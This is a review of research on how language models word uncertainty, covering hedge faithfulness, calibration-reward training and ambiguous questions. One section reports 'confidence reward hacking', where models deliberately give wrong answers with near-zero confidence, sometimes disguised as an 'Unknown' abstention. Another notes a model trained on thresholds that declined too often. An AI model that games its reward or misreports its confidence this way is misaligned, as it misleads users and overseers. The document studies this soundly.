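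If a model's confidence is spread evenly over the whole range, it gets a cMFG of 0.5 by never hedging and 0.75 by wording every answer as half-certain. A model can therefore get a middling cMFG even when its wording doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt.

### What MetaFaith's prompts achieve

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, all now old, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often sounded almost fully certain even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the researchers picked the best prompt for each model and dataset.

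MetaFaith is a procedure for writing better prompts. A strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The most successful kind of prompt describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", roughly a good sense of how reliable its own answers are, and adds examples of hedges. Another instructs the model to write down reflections on its confidence as it works towards an answer. Neither requires training or access to the model's internals.

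On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best kind of prompt raised GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 with a simple request to 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Across the datasets, accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

The prompts clearly help, but probably not mainly because they describe metacognition. When Liu and colleagues removed that description and kept the hedges, GPT-4o mini still scored 0.68 or 0.69, which is most of the improvement. A model that always sounded half-certain would also score 0.75 if its confidence were evenly spread, so the score alone can't show that the hedges follow the model's confidence.

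The researchers also tried three methods designed for factual calibration, on four models and four datasets. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompt that has the model set out facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Shifting Attention to Relevance, which gives more weight to the most meaningful tokens when estimating uncertainty, reduced it to 0.10–0.17. Temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses a model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, raised the score in 8 of the 16 cases and lowered it in 5.

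Some conflict between calibration and faithfulness is expected, because matching stated confidence to accuracy can move it further from the model's samples. But scores near 0.10 mean that the wording and the measured confidence were at almost opposite ends of the scale, and Shifting Attention to Relevance estimates uncertainty; it doesn't rewrite sentences. The results support the claim that improving the numerical estimate doesn't by itself improve the wording more strongly than they support the claim that calibration always damages faithfulness.

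### Hedges that change their meaning

A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them differently from people but consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agreed, a reader who knew this could read "perhaps" as 90% confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value would be 0.8. They then checked how well these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences.

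On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned to read its hedges on one kind of question would be off by about a quarter of the scale, on average, on another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence, which makes a low error easy to achieve. Most models appeared to keep their hedges in a fairly stable order across datasets, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with that marker and 0.27 without it (1 means an identical order), so the presence of a hedge is a much better guide to this model's confidence than the choice of hedge.

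The imagined listener also affects the wording. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different social roles. In a neutral setting, most models used either words or numbers to express uncertainty, or neither. When the models played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration varied widely between the roles. People also hedge more when they speak to superiors, but a human listener usually knows who is speaking to whom and can allow for the extra hedging.

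### "Very likely" from people and from GPT-4o

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people and several models use probability phrases. For people, they combined earlier psychological studies into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. For the models, they used a method they call VOCAL, which collects hedged answers and fits a score to each phrase so that the scores best predict which answers are right. The table shows their results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beside the official scales.

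| Phrase | Kent | IPCC | People's average | GPT-4o's fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | not defined | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | not defined | 90–100% | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 66–100% | 66% | 0% |
| I think | not defined | not defined | 63% | 71% |

People and the official scales roughly agree on what these phrases mean, but GPT-4o's scores put "I think" above "very likely", which readers would not expect. The scores are not the percentages of answers that were right, and they come from a single set of science questions. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same score, which suggests that the method had few examples of each. The table is good evidence that GPT-4o uses these phrases differently from people, but it doesn't reliably show how large the difference is.

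The mismatch also made predictions worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, scoring GPT-4o's hedges by their human meanings gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. The fitted scores raised it to about 0.6. Scores fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others, which suggests that many models share part of this vocabulary.

In all these studies, the model had to judge its own answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) removed that difficulty by supplying the probabilities. The researchers gave nine models lists of 100 forecasts, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the risk of a flood. The models chose one of the seven IPCC terms for how likely the event was, and one of seven terms from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain" for how certain the forecast was. To get a high score (the maximum was 1), a model had to choose terms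 that rose and fell with the numbers and use the whole range of terms.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices were on average within 8 percentage points of the midpoints of published ranges for the same terms. It scored 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept to middling terms such as "somewhat certain", even when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave them the summary statistics directly.

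This second result is less serious than it looks. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the forecasts. Even the most scattered forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" defensibly described them all. Choosing a word for a known probability now seems nearly solved in at least one strong model, but getting a trustworthy probability is a harder problem that remains.

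### Turning hedges into scores, and scores into hedges

To test hedges, researchers must first convert them into numbers. Many ask a large language model to rate each sentence, as Liu and colleagues did. Gemini's ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's, which is useful but far from perfect. Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained a much smaller model to do this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They collected 10,000 hedged sentences and had five people rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. On sentences kept for testing, the small model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

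The small model takes very little compute to run, but its test was somewhat easy because Tao and colleagues had discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, keeping only about a quarter of the 50,000 they had collected. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have reflected honest differences in interpretation. The researchers say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

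The researchers used this tool to test the effect of prompting a model to hedge if it is uncertain. On short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while GPT-5's stayed at 0.47, so the effect of the same instruction can vary widely between models.

Training can convert confidence into hedges without a special prompt. Tao and colleagues measured the semantic entropy of Qwen3-8B's answers to 200 questions and sorted the questions into five levels of confidence. Stronger models wrote sentences at each level, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. On a different set of questions, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28, and the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On questions from the original dataset, calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. (Training with rewards is another route.)

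A third option is to leave the model alone and edit its answer. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps, which an invented case can illustrate:

1. Estimate confidence in the original answer. Suppose the model writes "Webb arrived in 1641", and 90% of its samples agree.
2. Correct the estimate using earlier answers that someone has marked. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the corrected figure is 60%.
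3. Find suitable hedges in a prepared list, which records how confident each one sounds and how much readers differ about it. The program retrieves the five closest, perhaps including "probably".
4. Have a language model rewrite the sentence with their help, as "Webb probably arrived in 1641."

The "retrieval" in the name refers to this list of hedges, not to documents about Webb. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three datasets. When they estimated confidence from agreement between samples, the method cut the wording's calibration error by 45% to 59%. The improvement mostly held when the correction came from a different dataset.

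They also report greater "faithfulness", by which they mean that a reader who believed the hedge would be less surprised by the truth. In this report's sense of the word, the method makes answers less faithful by design, because it replaces the model's 90% with 60%. The "readers" in these tests were three small language models, which the researchers had checked against human ratings. The method also needs answers already marked right or wrong, so it can't help with Webb's motive.

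### Numbers, words or both

The case for numbers is that they mean nearly the same thing to everyone and that researchers can check them. Ulmer and colleagues also report that people tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. But a number can suggest more precision than it has. People often use round figures as approximations, and a listener may take a model's "65%" for the result of a calculation. Readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may also misinterpret the figure.

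Words fit easily into a sentence, and using a vague one can be honest when nobody could defend an exact figure. But a reader may take "possible" to mean 17% or 89%, and will usually assume that "very likely" means the same from a model as from a person. A model might also use the phrase differently on the next topic. These objections seem to me stronger for models than for people, because a listener can learn a colleague's habits, while a model's habits can change with the prompt.

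Giving both a word and a number, as in "probably 1641 (about 60%)", has the best support from the experiments on human readers. The number fixes the meaning of the word, and the word helps readers who would skip the number. However, Budescu's volunteers were reading ranges that climate scientists had set. Adding a number to a model's hedge makes the hedge clearer but no more accurate, and a model that produces the two separately may contradict itself. The combination is most useful where someone has checked the model's figures on similar questions. Even then, people may rely on the answer too much or too little.

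All three formats assume that the writer has a degree of confidence to express. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. When authors know too little about the processes involved, they should describe the evidence and the agreement without assigning a level of confidence. Under that rule, an answer about why Webb left would report limited evidence and low agreement and then give what the clerk wrote down, without a percentage or a "probably".

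## Why models give settled answers, and how training can change this

A prompt such as MetaFaith's can make a model hedge more. Without one, many models write "Webb arrived in 1641" when "probably 1641" would be fairer. A common explanation is that training rewards this. On this account, every model will sometimes lack the answer, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn from text. Most tests award no points for "I don't know", and human raters prefer confident answers. Developers want models that do well on tests and please raters, so training favours guessing.

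The best-known version of the part of the argument about facts and tests is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Much of the evidence about raters comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). The models in both papers are now old, and later work supports some parts of the argument better than others.

### Facts with no pattern to learn

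In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout their training text. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so a model can only guess a date that wasn't in its training text.

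Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into a proof about pretraining. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Anyone can use a language model for the easier task, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose a test of this kind contains equal numbers of true statements and random errors. Then, roughly:

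share of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misclassifies

The exact version subtracts two corrections. They are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, and when the model is well calibrated, as pretrained models usually are. A model with no information about a set of birthdays would misclassify about half the statements, so nearly all the birthdays it wrote would be wrong.

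The proof also gives a way to estimate the minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appears only once to estimate how much has not appeared at all.

This is a strong result about pretrained models, but it doesn't show that a finished chatbot must invent dates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions using a fixed list and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate (their word for producing plausible falsehoods). A chatbot can also search for the date, but if it finds nothing, it still has to choose between guessing and declining to answer.

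The proof makes the favorable assumption that the training text contains no errors. A widely copied mistake, such as a misread date for Webb's arrival, appears far more often than a rare fact, so the model will learn it thoroughly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training affects what a model does when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained made-up information.

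Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by giving it. That is more than 0 whenever there is any chance of being right, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday pays. Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The average for answering becomes:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

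This is above 0 only if *p* is above 0.75. A model with a 60% chance of being right about 1641 would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. With a 90% chance it would gain 0.6 points and should answer. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

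Some school examinations have used penalties like these for decades. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests of language models to adopt them and to state the threshold in the instructions. They argue that adding a few tests of honesty would achieve little while the tests that determine a model's reputation still reward guessing.

OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how much scoring matters, using results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table apply different penalties to those results.

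| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini wins narrowly. With any serious penalty it loses badly. But a program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both models in the last two rows, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed too often for those penalties. (Neither model knew of any penalty.)

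Kalai and colleagues show how tests score answers, but they don't measure how much this scoring changes the models. More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common method for training reasoning models. In RLVR, a program compares each answer with the correct one and rewards a match. Training therefore marks answers as right or wrong, as the tests do, and the experiments below measure how this affects models' confidence.

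Right-or-wrong marking explains why a model offers a date, but it doesn't fully explain why the model leaves out "probably". A grader that checks only the year gives "probably 1641" and "1641" the same mark. The raters' judgments help explain the assured tone.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, and newer tests such as ConfidenceBench score a model's confidence as well as its answers. The figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini show that a developer can produce a model that often declines to answer, despite the incentive to guess.

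### What raters prefer

Zhou and colleagues searched preference datasets for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore disliked hedges but did not favor emphatic certainty, and they preferred flat statements to both.

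Zhou and colleagues found the same order in a reward model, the program that developers train to predict raters' choices. They gave it questions about capital cities and varied how the responses began. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. They also found that the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested used more hedges than emphatic phrases before training on human feedback, but more emphatic phrases afterwards.

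The datasets alone are weak evidence. The difference in hedges is about half a percentage point, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse, since a writer who is unsure is more likely both to hedge and to be wrong. The reward model and the before-and-after comparison are stronger evidence.

Pretraining may also contribute. Ulmer and colleagues counted more expressions of certainty than hedges in all but one of several training datasets. But models have been found to hedge more before training on human feedback than after it, so the text they learned from cannot be the whole explanation.

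Reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. The researchers reduced this bias using a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to hedging. Afterwards, the models favoured hedges more, especially on wrong answers.

Preference training can also make models hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on the preferences of an AI judge. Across three tests, the model's uses of "seems to be" and its variants rose from 100 to 407, and "appears to be" rose from 798 to 1,681. Those counts don't show whether the new hedges were warranted. If judges or raters favor or penalize hedges regardless of how likely an answer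 is to be wrong, they can teach a model to hedge everywhere or never.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make that connection with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

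Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for being right. The second is a penalty equal to the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Suppose again that 1641 has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what the model earns for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
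| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Reporting the true 60% earns the highest average reward. Under plain RLVR, the model would average 0.60 whatever confidence it stated, so nothing would discourage it from claiming 100%.

The method works because the average reward simplifies to p² − (p − q)², where *p* is the real chance that the answer is right and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The penalty, (p − q)², is smallest when the two are equal, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Because p² grows with *p*, the model also gets a higher reward for choosing its most probable answer. If 1642 had a 30% chance of being right, the highest average reward for giving that year would be 0.09.

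Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model would see questions it could not reliably answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
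|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. RLVR also reduced the error there, but only because the model was right more often. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. On the other datasets, RLVR made calibration worse than it was before training, as the incentive argument predicts.

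### ConfTuner and behavioural calibration

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, while *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores only the confidence. After answering, the model assigns a probability to each confidence number it could write, from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score each number would receive, weights it by the model's probability of writing that number, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the model to reduce this total.

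For example, suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model is equally likely to write "60" or "90" after it. The average total is 0.285. If the model always wrote "60", the average total would be 0.24, the lowest possible. Developers only need to know whether each answer was right. They don't have to sample the model repeatedly or supply a target confidence.

On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, ConfTuner cut Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 and Ministral 8B's from 0.68 to 0.10. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42. Across four datasets not used in training, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen. The models were trained to give their confidence as a number, but they could also give it as high, medium or low, though these ratings were slightly worse at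 separating right answers from wrong ones. One of the four datasets, TruthfulQA, contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Calibration error on it was still between 0.20 and 0.35 after training, so the method may not do enough for historical mistakes that many books repeat.

Kalai and colleagues proposed a different goal, called behavioural calibration. A user sets a threshold, such as 75%, and the model should answer only when its chance of being right is higher. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put a random threshold in each training question, explained the matching penalty for wrong answers, and rewarded a small Qwen3 model accordingly.

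The training failed, and the model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold. It declined too often even when errors carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at the strictest threshold. Stating a penalty in a test's instructions may therefore not be enough to make a small model act on it, even after training on that instruction.

In their second method, Wu and colleagues leave the threshold out of the prompt and ask the model to state its confidence. They rescale the rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. A program then compares the stated confidence with every possible threshold and averages the rewards. If the model states 60%, its answer counts for thresholds up to 60%, and "I don't know" counts for the rest. The average is 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong. These match the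 rewards in the RLCR table, so the two approaches lead to the same formula.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could decline doubtful questions. On a hard mathematics test, the improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This score compares each model's results with its own results when it couldn't decline, so the higher score doesn't mean that the small model solved more problems than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which doesn't test mathematics, the small model's calibration error was about the same as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

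That result supports the claim that a model can learn to judge how reliable its answers are without learning more facts. The small model may have an advantage when it has no knowledge of a subject. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

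### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The balance between rewarding correctness and rewarding calibration matters a great deal. If developers rewarded calibration alone, a model that answered 1641 with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average. It could get a perfect score of 0 by claiming that Webb arrived in the year 3000 and stating 0% confidence.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking. They tested whether it happens in practice by training several small models with different rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions from which they had randomly removed two sources.

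| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the calibration penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration alone (Brier score) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the penalty doubled, the best average reward for an honest answer is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model then gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence near 0. As this predicts, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, dropping to almost nothing on a set of difficult mathematics problems but only slightly on an easier set. Sometimes the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a reader could easily mistake for honest abstention.

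The RLCR reward avoids the problem in theory, and in these experiments models trained with it were about as accurate as models trained on correctness alone. Tan and colleagues also proved exactly which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly. Some of these rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models trained with them usually leaned toward the less penalized error, as intended. A historian who would rather check too many claims than too few might want a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

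A safe reward can still train a model badly, however. A model trained with a reward that punishes confident errors especially heavily reached only 33% accuracy on the easier problems in that difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. The reward formula gave the model no incentive to fail, so something about the training process apparently caused the lower accuracy.

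### Accuracy and unfamiliar tasks

Developers are unlikely to adopt a method that makes their models noticeably less capable. RLCR reduced capability only slightly in the original experiments, but in *RL-ARC*, which introduces a variation on RLCR, Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger reduction with some models. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks such as trivia and science questions.

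| Model | Mathematics accuracy: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by less than one point but Llama's by more than seven. The loss therefore depends on the model, and the first results don't establish that models can generally be trained for calibration without losing accuracy.

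On unfamiliar tasks, an error of 0.20 is much better than 0.50, but a user still couldn't take "80%" literally. Llama's accuracy on these tasks also fell under every method, from 46.0% before the training to 40.5% after RLVR and 42.1% after RLCR.

Training before RLCR also affects the results. Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write analyses of uncertainty for 500 mathematics problems, trained a model to imitate those analyses and then applied RLCR. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the imitation training made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

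All these experiments used models with at most about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. They also tested transfer mainly to trivia, science and mathematics, where answer keys exist. Good calibration on those subjects is encouraging for a question such as the year Webb arrived, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model would handle a damaged register or two conflicting accounts.

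### Marking doubt while reasoning

A single confidence rating at the end of an answer covers the whole answer, even if only one step was doubtful. In 2026, researchers compared two kinds of training. One taught a model to state its confidence after finishing an answer, and the other taught it to write a special marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable. On factual questions, both methods sharply reduced overconfident errors and improved the answers. Either signal could also trigger a search for documents, and the marker can do so before the answer is finished.

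The two kinds of training seemed to change the models in different ways. Training the model to state its confidence at the end sharpened a distinction that the pretrained model already represented internally. Training with the marker required the model to learn which steps were risky, and mostly changed its last layers.

RL-ARC uses separate confidence levels for the answer and the reasoning. Suppose a model calculates from Webb's age at death that he arrived in 1641, and it is 90% confident in the year but only 50% confident in the calculation. If the year is right, the model loses some reward for the gap between the two confidence levels. If the year is wrong, it loses reward for any confidence in its reasoning, in addition to the usual penalty. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning therefore gets less reward than the same answer reached by good reasoning.

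As a side effect, the extra penalties make the reward no longer strictly proper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn the most by stating about 48%. RL-ARC did better on unfamiliar tasks, where the other methods were overconfident. Some of that advantage may come from this incentive to understate confidence, although Lee and Lee attribute it to the model's attention to its reasoning.

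Wu and colleagues keep the full text of an answer and highlight the doubtful steps, because replacing a step with "I don't know" would often make the rest incoherent. No one had labelled the individual steps, so the model had to learn which ones to doubt from whether its final answers were right. Its ratio of right to wrong claims improved by 0.183 on the same logarithmic scale, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain from declining whole answers was much larger, at 0.806, which suggests that models find it harder to identify a doubtful step than to doubt an answer as a whole. Marking steps could still be more useful for historical writing, since a paragraph about Webb might contain three dates from the register and one guess about his motive, and only the guess needs a warning.

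### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. This applies both when a model can't recall a date and when a question could refer to either of two people named John Webb.

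A company that wants brisk, unhedged answers from its chatbot may be able to ask for them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version of the spec listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not let customization override any principle above the level of a guideline, which leaves room for it to override guidelines.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Historical questions often contain such premises. If someone asks "Which creditor drove Webb out of town?" and no surviving source mentions a debt, a model that names a creditor is basing its answer on an unsupported premise.

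Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, treats calibration as part of honesty. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant. It also asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, which is a request for faithfulness rather than calibration.

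It is hard to tell how well models follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures also cover matters such as tone and following instructions, so a model could score 87% overall and still express uncertainty badly. The grader was also another OpenAI model.

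Written rules have an advantage over RLCR and similar methods because a developer doesn't need to know the answer to a question before asking a model to say that the sources don't answer it.

### Questions with no answer key

Like the tests of calibration, every reward described here depends on someone grading the answer. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

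Ambiguous and disputed questions may not have a single correct answer. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobiles. The question and answer alone don't show whether this is an error. Developers can train models to give several answers or represent several viewpoints, but this requires a reward that doesn't assume a single correct answer.

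Calibration training could do harm when the sources cannot settle a question. Suppose a dataset asks why Webb left, and its answer key gives "debt", which the compiler copied from a published history. A model that answers "debt" with 95% confidence receives an RLCR reward of about 0.998, almost the maximum. A model that answers "No surviving source gives a reason" with the same confidence receives about −0.90. Training would discourage the second answer, although it is better history. The model's confidence would come to reflect how likely its answer is to match the key, rather than how likely it is to be true.

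Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should do when abstention is the right response. It could state "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with confidence near 0% and mention what is missing. For Webb's motive, the first is more accurate, because a careful reader can establish that no reason was recorded. Confidence near 0% in "debt" would suggest that debt was an unlikely reason, which the register doesn't show either.

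The HotpotQA experiments with missing paragraphs tested a similar problem. The models learned to lower their confidence when the documents lacked the necessary facts, but the answer key still contained the original answer. Because the researchers knew what they had removed, they could have used a key that accepted "the documents do not contain the answer". The same could work for an archive, where researchers can check whether the clerk recorded a reason for Webb's departure even though they can't check the reason itself. Training could reward a model for reporting that the entry gives no reason, but this would not help it decide whether Webb left because of debt or religion.

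## Ambiguity: when a question has several readings

An answer key depends on everyone reading the question the same way. "When did John Webb leave the town?" has two readings because the register lists two men named John Webb, a cooper who left in 1664 and a schoolmaster who left in 1681. The user can often clarify with one word, but the model first has to detect the second reading and decide whether it is worth asking about.

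### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing context

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose a strict test. A question is ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because no single Georgia has both Tbilisi and Atlanta as its capital. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because the answers Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together.

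Some questions seem to have one answer until someone looks at the evidence. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so either date could be the answer.

A vague question has one reading but contains a word with no sharp boundary. Suppose the cooper was 52 when he left, and a user asks whether he was old. This is a hard case for the strict test, because "old" could mean over 50 or over 60, and the two definitions give opposite answers. But the user probably has neither cut-off in mind. Asking which one they meant would force them to invent one, so it is better for the model to say that he was 52.

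A question can have one clear meaning and still lack the context needed to answer it. "When will the next Olympics be held?" means the same thing every year, but the answer depends on the date. The answer to "What's my IP address?" depends on who is asking. A model may be able to get the missing facts from a clock or a network connection without asking the user. Researchers disagree about whether missing context counts as ambiguity. Lee and colleagues left both kinds of question out of their data, while Min and colleagues counted dependence on time as a type of ambiguity.

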